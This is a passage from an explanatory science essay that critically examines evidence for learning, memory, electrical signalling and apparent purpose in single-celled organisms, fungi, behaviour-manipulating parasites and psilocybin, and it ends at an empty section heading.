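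When a habituated *Stentor* divides, its daughter cells inherit the reduced response. Tags on proteins could explain this, because a dividing cell shares its proteins between its daughters. Bacteria can also store memories across generations, according to Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain*.

### A minimal circuit for habituation

Habituation needs very few parts. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (Pla-Mauri and Solé, 2026) describes a genetic circuit, simulated but not built, that would let *E. coli* habituate to pulses of a chemical. A receptor protein binds the chemical, and together they switch on two genes. One gene produces a fluorescent protein, which is the cell's response. The other produces a repressor, which reduces production of the fluorescent protein. The cell breaks down the fluorescent protein quickly and the repressor slowly, so some repressor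 is still there to weaken the response to the next pulse.

With X at a steady level, two equations describe the rest:

dI/dt = α·A − γ·I

dG/dt = β·A/(1 + I²) − λ·G

Here *A* = (Xx)²/(1 + (Xx)²) is the strength of the input, which is zero between pulses. The constants α and β set how fast the cell produces I and G, while γ and λ set how fast it loses them. The memory depends on γ being much smaller than λ. The circuit habituates because the factor 1/(1 + I²) shrinks as the repressor builds up.

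Suppose, using invented numbers, that each pulse adds one unit of the repressor I, and that a tenth of all the I present disappears before the next pulse. At the start of the first pulse there is no I, and the cell makes G at the full rate. At the start of the second, I is 0.9 and the rate is 55 per cent of full. The rate falls to 25 per cent at the third pulse, 14 per cent at the fourth and 9 per cent at the fifth. If the pulses then stop for 20 intervals, I falls to about 0.5 and the rate recovers to 80 per cent. The response weakens with repetition and recovers with rest, although the circuit contains only a receptor, a slowly decaying repressor and an output.

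Small changes to the circuit produce other kinds of learning. In Pla-Mauri and Solé's version for sensitisation, repressor I blocks a second repressor that normally represses the receptor, so each pulse leaves the cell with more receptors and a stronger response to the next pulse. If repressor I also represses the output, as in the first circuit, the response rises at first and later falls. A different chain of three proteins responds more strongly to spaced pulses than to a single long one, which resembles the spacing effect that Gelber reported. All these circuits work by making new proteins, so *Stentor* must use different chemistry, but the same logic could apply to chemical tags that build up quickly and disappear slowly.

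If *Stentor* rests after a series of taps, it habituates faster to the next series. The simplest circuit cannot do this. In the invented example, the second pulse after the rest produces G at 35 per cent of the full rate, compared with 55 per cent in the first series, but only because some of the old repressor is still there. The circuit's only memory is the level of I, so whenever its response has recovered to a given level, it habituates from there exactly as it did before.

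Ramdas and colleagues tested whether *Stentor* has another form of memory. A small piston tapped the dishes from below in two series of 60 taps. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart, and the rest between the series lasted one, two, three or five hours. The researchers tested 100 cells in each of the 12 combinations and recorded 144,000 responses. When taps came every minute and the rest lasted an hour, a typical cell's response fell to half its initial level after about 11 taps in the first series and 36 per cent fewer in the second.

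Because many cells had not fully recovered, the researchers also compared how fast the response fell in each series when starting from the same level. The rates differed between the two series in all 12 combinations. How well a cell had recovered did not predict how much faster it relearned. *Stentor* therefore appears to have at least two memories: one that lowers its response, and a slower one that changes how quickly the response falls next time.

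### Slime moulds and amoebas

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* habituates to quinine, a bitter chemical that normally slows it down. In an experiment described by Nishi and colleagues, Boisseau and colleagues made slime moulds cross a small bridge of agar jelly once a day to reach food. They tested three groups, of 68, 82 and 100 slime moulds. When the bridge contained quinine every day, the slime moulds crossed it faster and faster. After two days of plain bridges, quinine slowed them again. Crossing quinine bridges did not change how long they later took to cross a plain one, so they had not become faster in general.

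A slime mould that has learned to ignore a chemical can pass this on to another by fusing with it, as *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* notes. Fusion mixes the contents of the two cells, so it could transfer absorbed repellent as easily as any other molecular record. Habituation to a chemical is therefore harder to interpret than habituation to a tap, which leaves no substance in the cell.

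Nishi and colleagues reproduced the bridge results with a model in which the slime mould has only two parts, a front and a rear. It advances at a speed proportional to the difference in pressure between them:

dℓ/dt = γ·(p_rear − p_front)

Here ℓ is the position of the tip and γ is a constant. Quinine changes the pressure at the front directly, and chemicals that diffuse between the parts then change the pressure at the rear. Each day starts with the pressures from the end of the previous day, so earlier crossings affect later ones. With the best settings, the model's crossing times differed from the real ones by about 0.9 hours on average.

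Slime moulds can also keep time. In a 2008 experiment, researchers exposed *Physarum* to three regularly spaced puffs of cold, dry air, which made it slow down. When they left out the next puff, it often slowed down at about the time the puff was due. Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, report that 35 to 60 per cent of the samples slowed down this way, depending on the interval, and that only 10 per cent did so three times.

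Mueller and colleagues looked for the same ability in *Amoeba proteus*, a much smaller cell that crawls by pushing out parts of its body. They tested 21 cells one at a time in the dark, giving each four pulses of blue light with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness between pulses. The light slowed the fluid streaming inside the cells by about 60 to 70 per cent. After the fourth pulse, the light stayed off. When a fifth pulse was due, the typical streaming speed fell from 23 to 16 micrometres per second and then rose again. It did not fall significantly when the sixth and seventh pulses would have come.

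The researchers also report that 19 of the 21 cells slowed by more than 20 per cent at the first missing pulse, and that six of them did so at all three. But by their own measurements, before any light had come on, five cells slowed by that much in one stretch of darkness and eight in another. The slowing at the first missing pulse still stands out from this background, but the evidence that nearly a third of the cells kept the rhythm for several minutes is much weaker.

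Even if the effect is real, it may not involve anything like expecting the light. Many chemical processes in cells rise and fall rhythmically, and regular pulses could synchronize some of them, so that they continue for another cycle after the pulses stop. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from rhythms in actin, the protein scaffolding that drives the amoeba's movement. The effect appeared at all the intervals they used, which is evidence against a single fixed rhythm. They did not test cells with light at irregular times, which would show whether the slowing depends on regular pulses.

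### Learning without awareness

Single cells are capable of simple learning. Habituation is well established in *Stentor* and *Physarum*, and it is probably common, because the basic effect requires very little machinery. Fewer experiments support associative learning in single cells, and of these, Hennessey's has the best controls.

Humans can learn in these ways without being aware of it. People stop hearing a ticking clock, often without noticing that they have stopped. They can also learn to blink at a tone that comes just before a puff of air, even if they cannot say afterwards that the tone predicted the puff. A 2014 study of ferrets, described in Scientific American, suggests that single brain cells involved in the blink can learn the interval between the signal and the stimulus by themselves. The spinal cord can also learn some simple things without the brain.

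The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings, who studied learning in *Stentor* more than a century ago, wrote that if an amoeba were as large as a dog, people would credit it with pleasure, pain and hunger on the same basis as a dog. They may well do so, but the case for a dog's feelings rests on its brain's similarity to ours as well as on its behaviour. Some theorists treat a much more flexible form of associative learning as a marker of consciousness, but the experiments on *Paramecium*, *Stentor* and amoebas did not test for it.

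## What have experiments on fungi shown?

The biologist Nicholas Money believes that fungi are conscious, and he relies mainly on the experiment in which *Phanerochaete velutina* moved from one block of beech to another. When the researchers put the old block on fresh soil, more threads grew in some trays from the side that had faced the new wood. In *The fungal mind*, Money (2021) interprets this as evidence of spatial recognition, memory and intelligence, and concludes that the fungus is "a conscious organism".

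Money thinks consciousness implies awareness, and that an organism may show awareness by responding to its surroundings. He accepts that all living things are sensitive but fewer are conscious. However, he follows Arthur Reber, who attributes consciousness to every cell, in arguing that nobody can identify a level of awareness that separates conscious animals from unconscious ones. He therefore thinks we should recognise different versions of consciousness "from apes to amoebas". He does not claim that fungi have rich emotional lives, only that they show the biological rudiments of such abilities.

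The lack of a clear threshold does not show that fungi are conscious. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but a newborn is clearly not an adult. Consciousness could likewise fade out somewhere between apes and amoebas. Money's term "awareness" is also ambiguous. If it means responding flexibly to their surroundings, fungi have it, and Money is saying little more than that they have cognition. If it means experience, responsiveness is not enough, since a patient under anaesthetic can respond to a cut without feeling it.

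Money (2022), in *Mushroom Minds*, admits that it is easy to mistake a purely physical reaction for something more intentional. He thinks part of the difference is whether the organism has options. The fungus tends to repeat what led it to food, but not every time, and he considers this variability critical. But variability can arise by chance, as it does even among genetically identical bacteria. Money also credits fungi with a very primitive self-awareness, citing the philosopher Rupert Glasgow on "minimal selfhood", although in the sentence he quotes, Glasgow says that minimal selfhood need not imply consciousness.

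Some of Money's other examples are good evidence of memory in a thin sense. After German researchers heated fungi from grassland soil until they stopped growing, the fungi recovered only in patches, as several small colonies. Fungi that had first gone through a milder warm spell recovered quickly and kept spreading evenly, and this protection lasted for up to 24 hours. Parise and colleagues mention a similar effect in yeast, which reacts less strongly to a second osmotic shock, such as a sudden rise in salt, than to the first. The first stress probably switches on defences that stay on for a while, much as a suntan from past sunshine gives some protection against more.

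### How the fungus leaves one block for another

Fukasawa and colleagues used 180 trays of soil to find out when *Phanerochaete* abandons its old wood. The old blocks were 0.5, 2 or 4 cubic centimetres, and the new ones came in six sizes from 0.5 to 36. Each of the 18 combinations had ten trays. The fungus had 48 days to establish itself in the new block. The researchers then scraped the old block clean, put it on fresh soil and waited eight days to see whether anything grew out.

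Threads grew out of 67 per cent of the old blocks. Regrowth was rare when the new block had a volume of 16 or 36 cubic centimetres. When the new block was 2 cubic centimetres or less, threads regrew from every old block of 2 or 4 cubic centimetres, but not from some of the smallest old blocks. Regrowth became rare when the new block's volume reached a point somewhere between 4 and 16 cubic centimetres, whatever the size of the old block.

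The researchers had expected the relative size of the two blocks to matter most. If the fungus were weighing one block against the other, a larger old block should have required a larger new one to draw the fungus away. The size of the old block did affect the odds of regrowth, but the threshold stayed within the same range. That range is wide because the experiment included no new blocks between 4 and 16 cubic centimetres. The threshold may also depend on the size of the tray, which limits how far the fungus can spread to collect the nutrients it needs to occupy new wood. The researchers also did not check whether any living fungus remained in the old blocks that showed no regrowth.

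Fukasawa and Ishii later tested whether distance matters, using 40 dishes and new blocks of 4 or 8 cubic centimetres. They expected the fungus to leave its old block more often for nearby wood, because reaching it should take less energy. It did, leaving in 14 of the 20 dishes where the new block was one centimetre away and in 7 of the 20 where it was 15 centimetres away. The size of the new block had no significant effect, perhaps because the two sizes were too similar.

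However, the photographs did not support the explanation about energy. The fungus had already spread more than 15 centimetres across the soil before the researchers added the new wood. A nearby block therefore landed behind the growing edge, where most of the nutrients were going, and the threads often colonised it from the far side, as if growing back. Fukasawa and Ishii suggest that two parts of the network responded more or less independently, and that the small part near the old block moved into the new wood and left the old because it had few nutrients to spare. If so, no part of the fungus needs to compare the advantages and disadvantages of the two blocks.

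In a later experiment, Fukasawa arranged the food in a circle. According to BBC Science Focus' *Fungi could be conscious. Here's what that means*, the fungus left the centre uncovered, as if it had "decided" that there was enough food around the edge and had communicated this throughout the network. But Fukasawa and colleagues note that threads connecting pieces of wood tend to thicken, while unconnected threads die back. This could clear the middle of the circle even if no part of the network registered the circle as a whole. Fukasawa prefers to treat intelligence as a sliding scale, so that biologists can compare humans with other organisms. This is a reasonable way to study the evolution of behaviour, but an organism's place on the scale is not evidence of whether it has experiences.

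### Does it remember where the food was?

The evidence for a sense of direction is weaker than Money suggests. Fukasawa and colleagues found significantly more regrowth on the side that had faced the new wood in only two of the 18 combinations of block sizes. In one, both blocks were 0.5 cubic centimetres, and in the other, the old block was 4 cubic centimetres and the new one was 1. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 18 comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance.

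A second analysis, of all the trays together, gives stronger support for some lasting effect. The direction of growth before the move predicted the direction afterwards. If the side facing the new wood had a share of growth ten percentage points higher before the move, its share was about five points higher afterwards. The size of the new block made no significant difference.

The old block may simply have contained more living threads on one side. During the first stage, the fungus had grown mostly towards the new wood, and threads inside the old block may have become concentrated on that side. When the researchers scraped the surface clean, those threads would have remained inside and could have grown out again. Fukasawa and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but they would still call it a kind of memory, because memory in the human brain also depends partly on the structure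 of a network.

Whether the fungus's regrowth counts as memory depends largely on how memory is defined. A shrub with more buds on its sunny side will also grow back more thickly there after pruning, and its buds are a record of past sunlight. If that counts as memory, so does the fungus's regrowth, but memory in this sense requires very little.

The researchers claim only that the fungus retained its direction of growth. They consider it inappropriate to say that it remembered where the wood was, because they had placed the old block near one edge of the tray, so the side facing the new wood also had more open soil, and they had no trays without a new block for comparison. Money makes a stronger claim, writing that the fungus remembered a food reward and tried to repeat its success.

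In November 2025, Parise and colleagues published an experiment designed to avoid the problem of uneven threads. They grew *Laccaria bicolor*, a fungus that lives in partnership with tree roots, on agar jelly. In 23 dishes they put half a dried pea 1.5 centimetres to one side of the centre. Other dishes had no pea, or two on opposite sides. The researchers later cut a disc one centimetre wide from the centre of each dish and moved it to fresh agar, keeping its orientation. The threads then had to grow down through the disc before they could spread outwards, which should have reduced the effect of any surplus of threads on one side.

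To measure which way the fungus grew, they used a simple index:

asymmetry = (A − B)/(A + B)

Here *A* is the area of fungus on the side where the pea had been and *B* is the area on the other side. The index is 1 if all the growth is on the pea's side, −1 if it is all on the other side, and 0 if the two areas are equal. Over four weeks, each group's average index stayed between −0.03 and 0.03, so the fungus showed no memory of the pea's direction.

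This was not a strict replication, and it is only weak evidence against memory in *Phanerochaete*. *Laccaria* normally gets its sugar from a living tree, whereas *Phanerochaete* gets it from dead wood. In this experiment, *Laccaria* grew without a tree, on a jelly that already contained food. More importantly, it had not grown towards the pea even while the pea was there, so it had no lopsided growth to retain. A better test would use a wood-rotting fungus that grows towards its food, and measure how much living fungus each side of the block contains before the move.

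Parise and colleagues also found a false sign of memory. After the move, fungi that had been near peas formed about 13 raised ridges on average, compared with about 7 for the others. When the researchers repeated the experiment but moved only the fungus, without the agar underneath, the difference disappeared. Chemicals from the peas, perhaps plant hormones, had probably soaked into the agar and travelled with it to the new dish. Donald Jensen had made a similar objection to Beatrice Gelber's work on *Paramecium*.

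### From electrical spikes to "words"

Every living cell moves ions (charged atoms) across its membrane, which creates a voltage between the inside and the outside. Nerve cells send signals through brief changes in this voltage, called action potentials. Fungi have no nerves, but electrodes in a mycelium or a mushroom also record changes in voltage. The question is what causes these changes and whether they do anything for the fungus.

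Andrew Adamatzky, who also studied slime moulds in mazes, made the best-known claim about fungi. His paper *Language of fungi derived from their electrical spiking activity* (2022) reports recordings from four species: ghost fungi, enoki, split gill and caterpillar fungi. He pushed pairs of needle electrodes into the mushrooms or the material they were growing on, and recorded the voltage between each pair's electrodes once a second for one and a half to five days. A computer program then picked out the spikes.

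The paper's summary gives the duration of a spike as 1 to 21 hours, but the preprint, *Language of fungi derived from electrical spiking activity* (2021), reports an average interval between spikes of 41 minutes in split gill and 92 to 116 minutes in the other species. Spikes that last at least an hour can hardly follow one another every 41 minutes.

Adamatzky grouped successive spikes into the same "word" if the gap between them was no longer than a set maximum. The length of a word was the number of spikes in it. He tried two maximum gaps, the average interval between spikes for the species and twice that interval. With the shorter gap, the average word length was between 3.3 and 4.7 spikes, depending on the species. He compared this with the English average of 4.8 letters. With the longer gap, the averages were between 7 and 8.9 spikes.

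The comparison with English is much less striking once one asks what meaningless pulses would produce. Suppose that pulses occur at random, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, with an average interval *a*. The probability that the next interval is longer than the maximum gap θ, and so ends the word, is e^(−θ/a). The average number of pulses in a word is one divided by that probability:

average word length = e^(θ/a)

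If pulses are timed at random, the average word has about 2.7 pulses when the maximum gap equals the average interval, and about 7.4 when it is twice that. Most of the fungal averages are somewhat higher, as one would expect if the spikes come in clusters, but they are close to these figures. The length of the words therefore depends heavily on Adamatzky's choice of gap and is not evidence of a language.

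The "vocabulary" of up to 50 words has a similar weakness. Two words count as different only if they contain different numbers of spikes, a method Adamatzky describes as primitive. He also assumed that fungi use the spikes to communicate, so the analysis could not show that they do. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, he told The Independent that it was not known whether the patterns were communication or an effect of growth.

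The plant scientist Michael Blatt, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum and four colleagues published a reply in 2024. Language Log's *Mushroom language?* quotes their argument that the patterns have none of the characteristics of language, and that the voltages probably come from noise and the equipment. They recall that in the 1970s the polygraph expert Cleve Backster put electrodes in yogurt and recorded changes of up to several tens of millivolts, which he took for communication between bacteria. Adamatzky's spikes reached at most about 2 millivolts. Blatt and colleagues think slight vibrations or movement of the electrode tip could have caused them.

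Even Nicholas Money rejects the idea that fungi have an electrical language. He thinks their electrical activity is no better evidence of language than the fact that fruit and vegetables can power a small light bulb. But he thinks slow electrical pulses might provide useful information to a growing fungus.

### Better recordings

Buffi, Giangaspero and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of electrical signals in fungal mycelia in response to external stimuli*, tried to exclude some of these errors. They put their equipment inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks electrical interference. In earlier work without a cage, people walking past the incubator or window shades closing automatically had changed the readings. They also replaced the needles with flat gold electrodes on a circuit board and put a drop of liquid food on each. One drop in each pair contained spores of *Fusarium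 oxysporum*, a common soil fungus, whose threads took about four days to reach the other electrode.

Around that time a new signal appeared, with frequencies above 1.5 hertz (cycles per second). Overall, the signal from the 24 pairs of electrodes with fungus had about 17 times the power of the signal from the 8 pairs without, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the presence of the fungus affects the signal. It does not quite show that the fungus generates the signal, because a damp mat of threads also connects the electrodes electrically and could change what they pick up.

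The researchers therefore added four chemicals that interfere with living cells. If the fungus was producing the signal, harming it should have altered the signal. Cycloheximide, which stops cells from making proteins, reduced the signal's average power by 74 per cent compared with water. The average was more than ten times higher with voriconazole and sodium azide than with water. The researchers could not assess calcimycin because the liquid used to dissolve it suppressed the signal by itself, probably by interfering with the electrodes.

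None of the four differences was statistically significant. Each treatment had only three pairs of electrodes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, or produced large differences by chance. Buffi and colleagues treat the fall after cycloheximide as confirmation that the signal is biological. The comparison between electrodes with and without fungus supports that conclusion better than the chemical tests do.

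The recordings by Buffi and colleagues are not evidence for Adamatzky's "words" either. They found a much faster kind of activity, with more than one cycle per second, in a different species. Adamatzky took one reading per second, which is too slow to follow such a signal. His signal may therefore not be biological even if theirs is.

The strongest evidence so far comes from *Microelectrode array measurements of fungal mycelium reveal growth-associated electrical activity* (Ablonczy, Patranabish and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers let *Ganoderma lucidum*, a wood-rotting fungus, grow across an array of 59 tiny electrodes and photographed its growth for 160 hours. Unlike a pair of large needle electrodes, many small electrodes close together can show where a signal comes from.

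Before the fungus arrived, the electrodes recorded only background noise of about 10 microvolts, or millionths of a volt. Spikes appeared as the growing edge approached, starting at the electrodes it reached first. Most spikes were smaller than 500 microvolts. Activity at an electrode gradually declined after the edge had passed. At the end of the experiment, the average voltage was 16.3 microvolts at the 38 electrodes with fungus nearby and 6.1 microvolts at the 21 without.

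Two more runs with a different arrangement of agar also produced activity as the fungus grew, whereas an array without fungus stayed close to its starting level. Condensation is an unlikely cause, because the chamber was already damp before any spikes appeared. The researchers also shook the equipment, which produced a signal easy to distinguish from the slower spikes. When they added bleach at the end of one run, the spikes briefly became larger, then fell to about their original level within two hours.

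The bleach test would be more convincing with repeats, but the order in which the electrodes became active is hard to explain as an equipment fault. Fluctuations in the electric currents through growing hyphae are also a plausible cause of the spikes. Earlier measurements showed current flowing into a hypha's growing tip and out again further back. Ablonczy and colleagues have not identified the mechanism, so they avoid the term "action potential". The spikes last for seconds, whereas action potentials typically last one or two milliseconds in nerve cells and 3 to 20 seconds in plants.

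### Is the signal a message?

These experiments make it likely that fungi produce some of the recorded electrical activity. Whether that activity carries information depends on what "information" means. A researcher can tell from the spikes where the fungus is growing, but the spikes may be a by-product that the fungus doesn't use for anything.

To show that the fungus uses these electrical signals, researchers would have to find that a signal from one part changes what another part does. They could block the signal and see whether distant threads fail to respond to food or damage, or imitate it and see whether the threads respond when nothing has happened. Buffi and colleagues mention work from the 1990s in which spikes appeared when a fungus met a block of wood or came under pressure. This shows that the activity can depend on conditions, but not that the rest of the fungus uses it. Buffi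 and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the signal they recorded conveys information or merely reflects ions moving in growing threads. Two reviews, *Electrical signaling in fungi* (2025) and *Fungal Frontiers in (Bio)sensing* (2026), also treat the function of the signals as an open question.

To coordinate a large network, a signal would have to travel through it. Adamatzky (2026), in *Propagation of electrical spike trains in substrates colonised by oyster fungi*, reports that spikes travel at about 0.7 centimetres a minute. He recorded a single specimen for 15 days with eight pairs of electrodes in a row, two centimetres apart. Spikes tended to reach neighbouring pairs about three minutes apart. This pattern disappeared when he shuffled the spike times, which he took as a sign of a biological origin.

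Shuffling shows that the order is not accidental, but a patch of drying or cooling moving slowly through the wood shavings could produce the same order. Recordings from shavings without fungus would help to exclude this, but Adamatzky describes none. It is also unclear how he could have measured the longer delays that he uses to support his estimate, because he matched spikes only if they occurred within five minutes of each other. At the speed he reports, a spike would take six minutes to travel past two pairs of electrodes and 21 minutes to reach the end of the row.

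Even a real travelling spike might be a side effect of something else. Money notes that the fluid inside hyphae can carry material at a few millimetres a minute, not much slower than Adamatzky's spikes. Chemicals in that fluid could coordinate the fungus's activity, with the voltage changing only as they pass. And if fungi do communicate electrically, they would not need anything like a language. As Language Log points out, bacteria may communicate by releasing a chemical that indicates little more than their presence.

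None of these experiments tested whether fungi have experiences. *Fungi as Turing automata with oracles* (Schumann, Adamatzky and colleagues, 2024) attributes a minimal amount of consciousness to mycelium, but it defines consciousness as a mathematical phenomenon, the arbitrary modification of an arithmetic function. A fungus could meet that definition whether or not it has experiences.

Money calculates that the densest mycelium could pack about as many hyphae into a cubic centimetre as there are neurons in the same volume of brain, roughly 68 million. But he concedes that each neuron interacts with thousands of others and that hyphae are far less connected. Organs other than the brain also produce electrical activity. Buffi and colleagues compare the frequencies in their fungus with those of the heart, which beats about once a second, and of the intestine, where slow electrical waves help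 to move food along. We do not normally think that an intestine has experiences of its own because it produces these waves.

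## Do parasites and mind-altering drugs have aims of their own?

*Phanerochaete* moves only its own threads, but some fungi change how an animal behaves. *Ophiocordyceps* lives inside carpenter ants for weeks. Late in the infection, the ant wanders away from its colony, climbs a plant, bites into it and dies with its jaws locked. The fungus then grows out of the body and releases its spores. *Mechanisms behind the Madness* (de Bekker, Beckerson and Elya, 2021) explains that the fungus depends on where the ant dies. When researchers moved the dead ants elsewhere or changed the light around them, the fungus largely failed to develop its fruiting body.

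The ant's last acts therefore help the fungus but not the ant. They are also well timed, since infected ants bite at around midday. The details of the infection suggest an explanation other than a plan by the fungus, though someone who already believes that fungi are conscious could easily see a plan here.

### Inside an infected ant

The fungus does not control the ant from inside its brain. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes et al., 2011) reports that the head of a biting ant is full of fungal cells, which surround the brain and lie between the muscle fibres but do not enter either. The jaw muscles had wasted. Some ants seemed to survive for up to six hours after biting, but those the researchers filmed did little except twitch their legs. They did not react when an ant of another species came close, although healthy ants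 are very aggressive towards them.

The locked jaws may be partly a mechanical effect. According to de Bekker and colleagues, fungal cells make up about 40 per cent of the biomass in the jaw muscles, where they force the fibres apart and damage them. The climbing is harder to explain mechanically, because other fungi destroy the tissues of living insects without causing such precise behaviour. Hunger may contribute, since infected ants show signs of starvation and starving insects become restless, but starving insects do not climb to a high point and fasten themselves there.

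The remaining explanation is chemical, and there are many candidates. While the ant climbs and bites, the fungus strongly activates a gene for what looks like a toxin, along with genes for many small proteins whose function is unknown. *Gene expression during zombie ant biting behavior* reports that 80 per cent of the fungal genes that became more active only during biting had no counterpart in related fungi that kill insects without steering them. A computer analysis in *Using machine learning to predict protein–protein interactions* predicts that some of the fungus's proteins bind to the ant's receptors for dopamine and octopamine, which affect movement and foraging. De Bekker and colleagues stress that nobody has yet proved any of the proposed mechanisms.

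The fungus can manipulate only certain hosts. In *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite*, researchers injected it into several species of ant. It killed even species that it never infects in the wild, but only the two species that it manipulates in nature bit before they died. In another experiment, the fungus grew in a dish beside ant brains and released different chemicals depending on the species. It therefore responds to its host, but it does not seem able to work out how to control an unfamiliar one. We would expect this if it had inherited a set of chemicals that happen to work on particular ants.

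Precise timing does not require a plan either. *Entomophthora muscae*, a fungus that does enter its host's brain, kills house flies at dusk. Infected flies kept in constant darkness died at no particular time of day, although healthy flies keep a daily rhythm in the dark. Flies that spent the first 72 hours after infection in a normal cycle of light and dark, and were then kept in darkness, died at about the same time as each other. De Bekker and colleagues infer that the fly's own clock does not set the time of death. The fungus may have its own clock, since it has a gene for a light-sensitive protein similar to one in the daily clock of a bread mould.

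### A function without a plan

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can reach beyond the body that carries it. A beaver's genes affect its dam as well as its teeth, and a parasite's genes can affect its host's behaviour. Natural selection favours such effects if they help copies of the gene spread, just as it favours sharper teeth.

Natural selection can lead a fungus to make ants climb to a suitable height without any fungus representing that height or preferring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two variants of a fungus are equally common. One causes an average of 1 new infection for every ant it kills. The other makes a chemical that leads ants to die slightly higher up, where the wind carries spores further, and so causes 1.1. After *n* generations, the second variant outnumbers the first by 1.1ⁿ to 1. That is about 117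 to 1 after 50 generations, so the second variant makes up more than 99 per cent of the population. Further small changes in the chemical can spread in the same way, until the ants climb to a suitable height.

Selection could also have shaped side effects of illness into more precise manipulation. De Bekker and colleagues note that *Metarhizium brunneum*, a fungus not known for manipulating its hosts, makes infected ants move towards light and take less interest in their nestmates.

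Viruses are a clearer case, because a virus has no metabolism and does not regulate itself. Spongy moth caterpillars infected with a certain virus climb before they die, and this climbing depends on a single viral gene. The gene's product inactivates a hormone the caterpillar needs to moult, and researchers suspect that the caterpillar then keeps feeding high up instead of moulting. Other viruses make caterpillars climb without needing this gene, so there must be more than one mechanism. If a virus can make a caterpillar climb without having a plan, a similar climb by an infected ant is poor evidence that the fungus has a plan.

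Natural selection can give the ant's behaviour a purpose, in the sense of a function, without anyone having intended it. This doesn't prove that *Ophiocordyceps* has no experiences, since natural selection also gave humans hunger and fear, and we feel both.

### Cicadas on drugs

The fungus *Massospora cicadina* spreads from living cicadas. It destroys the end of the abdomen, including the genitals, and replaces it with a mass of spores, while the cicada keeps moving and courting. Cooley, Marshall and Hill found that infected males flick their wings exactly when a receptive female would (*A specialized fungal parasite (Massospora cicadina) hijacks the sexual signals*, 2018). Other males respond by trying to mate with them, which apparently spreads the spores.

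Infected males give the female signal only in the first of the infection's two stages. In the second, the fungus produces resting spores that lie dormant until the next generation of cicadas, so attracting other males would no longer help it spread. A human strategist might also drop a trick once it stopped being useful, and natural selection would produce the same pattern because it favours the signal only when the signal leads to new infections. Cooley and colleagues accordingly describe the behaviour as an extended phenotype of the fungus.

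Chemists have also found cathinone, a stimulant related to amphetamine, in cicadas infected with *M. cicadina*, and psilocybin, the main psychoactive compound in "magic mushrooms", in cicadas infected with a related species. Either drug might explain why the insects are so active and so eager to mate, but nobody has shown that it does. De Bekker and colleagues recommend giving the compounds to healthy insects to see whether they behave the same way.

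It is also unclear why mushrooms make psilocybin. *Wherefore the Magic?*, a 2026 review, gives several reasons to doubt that it serves only as a defence against animals. Soft mushrooms do not live long and can release tens of millions of spores an hour, so there may be little to gain from protecting them. The drug also acts slowly, at least in vertebrates, so the animal has already eaten the mushroom before it feels any effect. Another possibility is that psilocybin changes insects' behaviour in ways that help spread the spores. Under either hypothesis, its effects on human minds are probably accidental, and nothing suggests that mushrooms evolved to teach people anything.

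### From a molecule to a change in behaviour

Psilocybin is largely inactive until the body converts it into psilocin by removing a phosphate group. Ibi, Takaba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contribution of the Serotonin 5‐HT2A Receptor to the Therapeutic Effect of Psilocin* that psychedelics cause hallucinations by activating the 5-HT2A receptor in the cerebral cortex. This receptor is a protein on the surface of nerve cells that normally responds to serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. Psilocin is similar enough in shape to serotonin to activate it too.

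Mago, Deane and colleagues (2026) note in *Computational spirits* that 5-HT2A receptors are most densely packed in the primary visual cortex and in networks involved in more abstract thought. This may be why psychedelics affect both what people see and their sense of who they are. For *Short- and long-term modulation of rat prefrontal cortical activity*, Purple, Gupta and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons near the front of rats' brains and found that psilocybin brought out a fast rhythm of about 100 cycles per second.

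Psilocybin also changes the connections between neurons. Peña (2026), in *How psilocybin reshapes brain circuits*, describes a study in which the drug made mice grow new dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions where one neuron receives signals from another. It also made them twitch their heads rapidly, which researchers use as a stand-in for hallucinations. The two effects depended on different pathways in the cell. In other experiments on mice, two types of neuron in the frontal cortex grew more spines after a dose, but only one type was necessary for the drug to relieve signs of stress.

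These changes can affect what an animal does. *Psilocybin modulates social behaviour in male and female mice* reports that four hours after a dose, females showed more interest in an unfamiliar mouse, though the result was barely statistically significant. Males showed no such change. A drug that blocks the 5-HT2A receptor weakened psilocybin's effect on social behaviour.

Nothing in this chain requires the molecule to have a goal. Psilocin activates a receptor because of its shape and electric charge, which would be the same in a glass of water. If someone sees the walls breathe, the experience depends on millions of neurons in that person's brain and belongs to the person, not the molecule.

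### Does the drug need an experience to work?

Psychiatrists disagree about whether psychedelics help patients through the experience itself or through changes in the brain that would happen without it. *Psilocybin restores social drive in an autism mouse model even under anesthesia* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study, published in *Nature Communications*, that tried to separate the two. Mice with genetic traits related to autism became more sociable after a single dose of psilocybin. The change was lasting, and it also appeared in mice that were under anaesthesia during the drug's immediate effects.

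If the anaesthetic prevented the mice from experiencing anything, psilocybin can change social behaviour without a psychedelic experience. We cannot be sure it did, because an anaesthetised mouse cannot report whether it is dreaming. Human patients often say that what they saw or understood during the experience helped them, and a study in mice cannot show that they are wrong.

The lasting effects of psilocybin in mice may also be unreliable. EARA's *Mouse study sheds light on reproducibility of psilocybin research* describes five Californian laboratories that ran the same experiments with the same dose. Ten minutes after the injection, the mice were clearly more anxious. After 24 hours, the laboratories found no consistent effect on anxiety, signs of depression, fear or social interaction. They traced the differences between their results to details such as the sex of the person caring for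 the mice and the time of day. *A multi-institutional investigation of psilocybin’s effects on mouse behavior*, an earlier version of the study, reports about 200 mice in total per experiment, which is large for this kind of research.

This does not directly contradict the anaesthesia study, since a drug might make unsociable mice more sociable without affecting ordinary ones. But other laboratories need to repeat that study before it supports firm conclusions. If the result holds up, it will show that a molecule without aims can change how much one animal seeks the company of another, possibly without the animal feeling anything at the time.

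### Why people find minds where there are none

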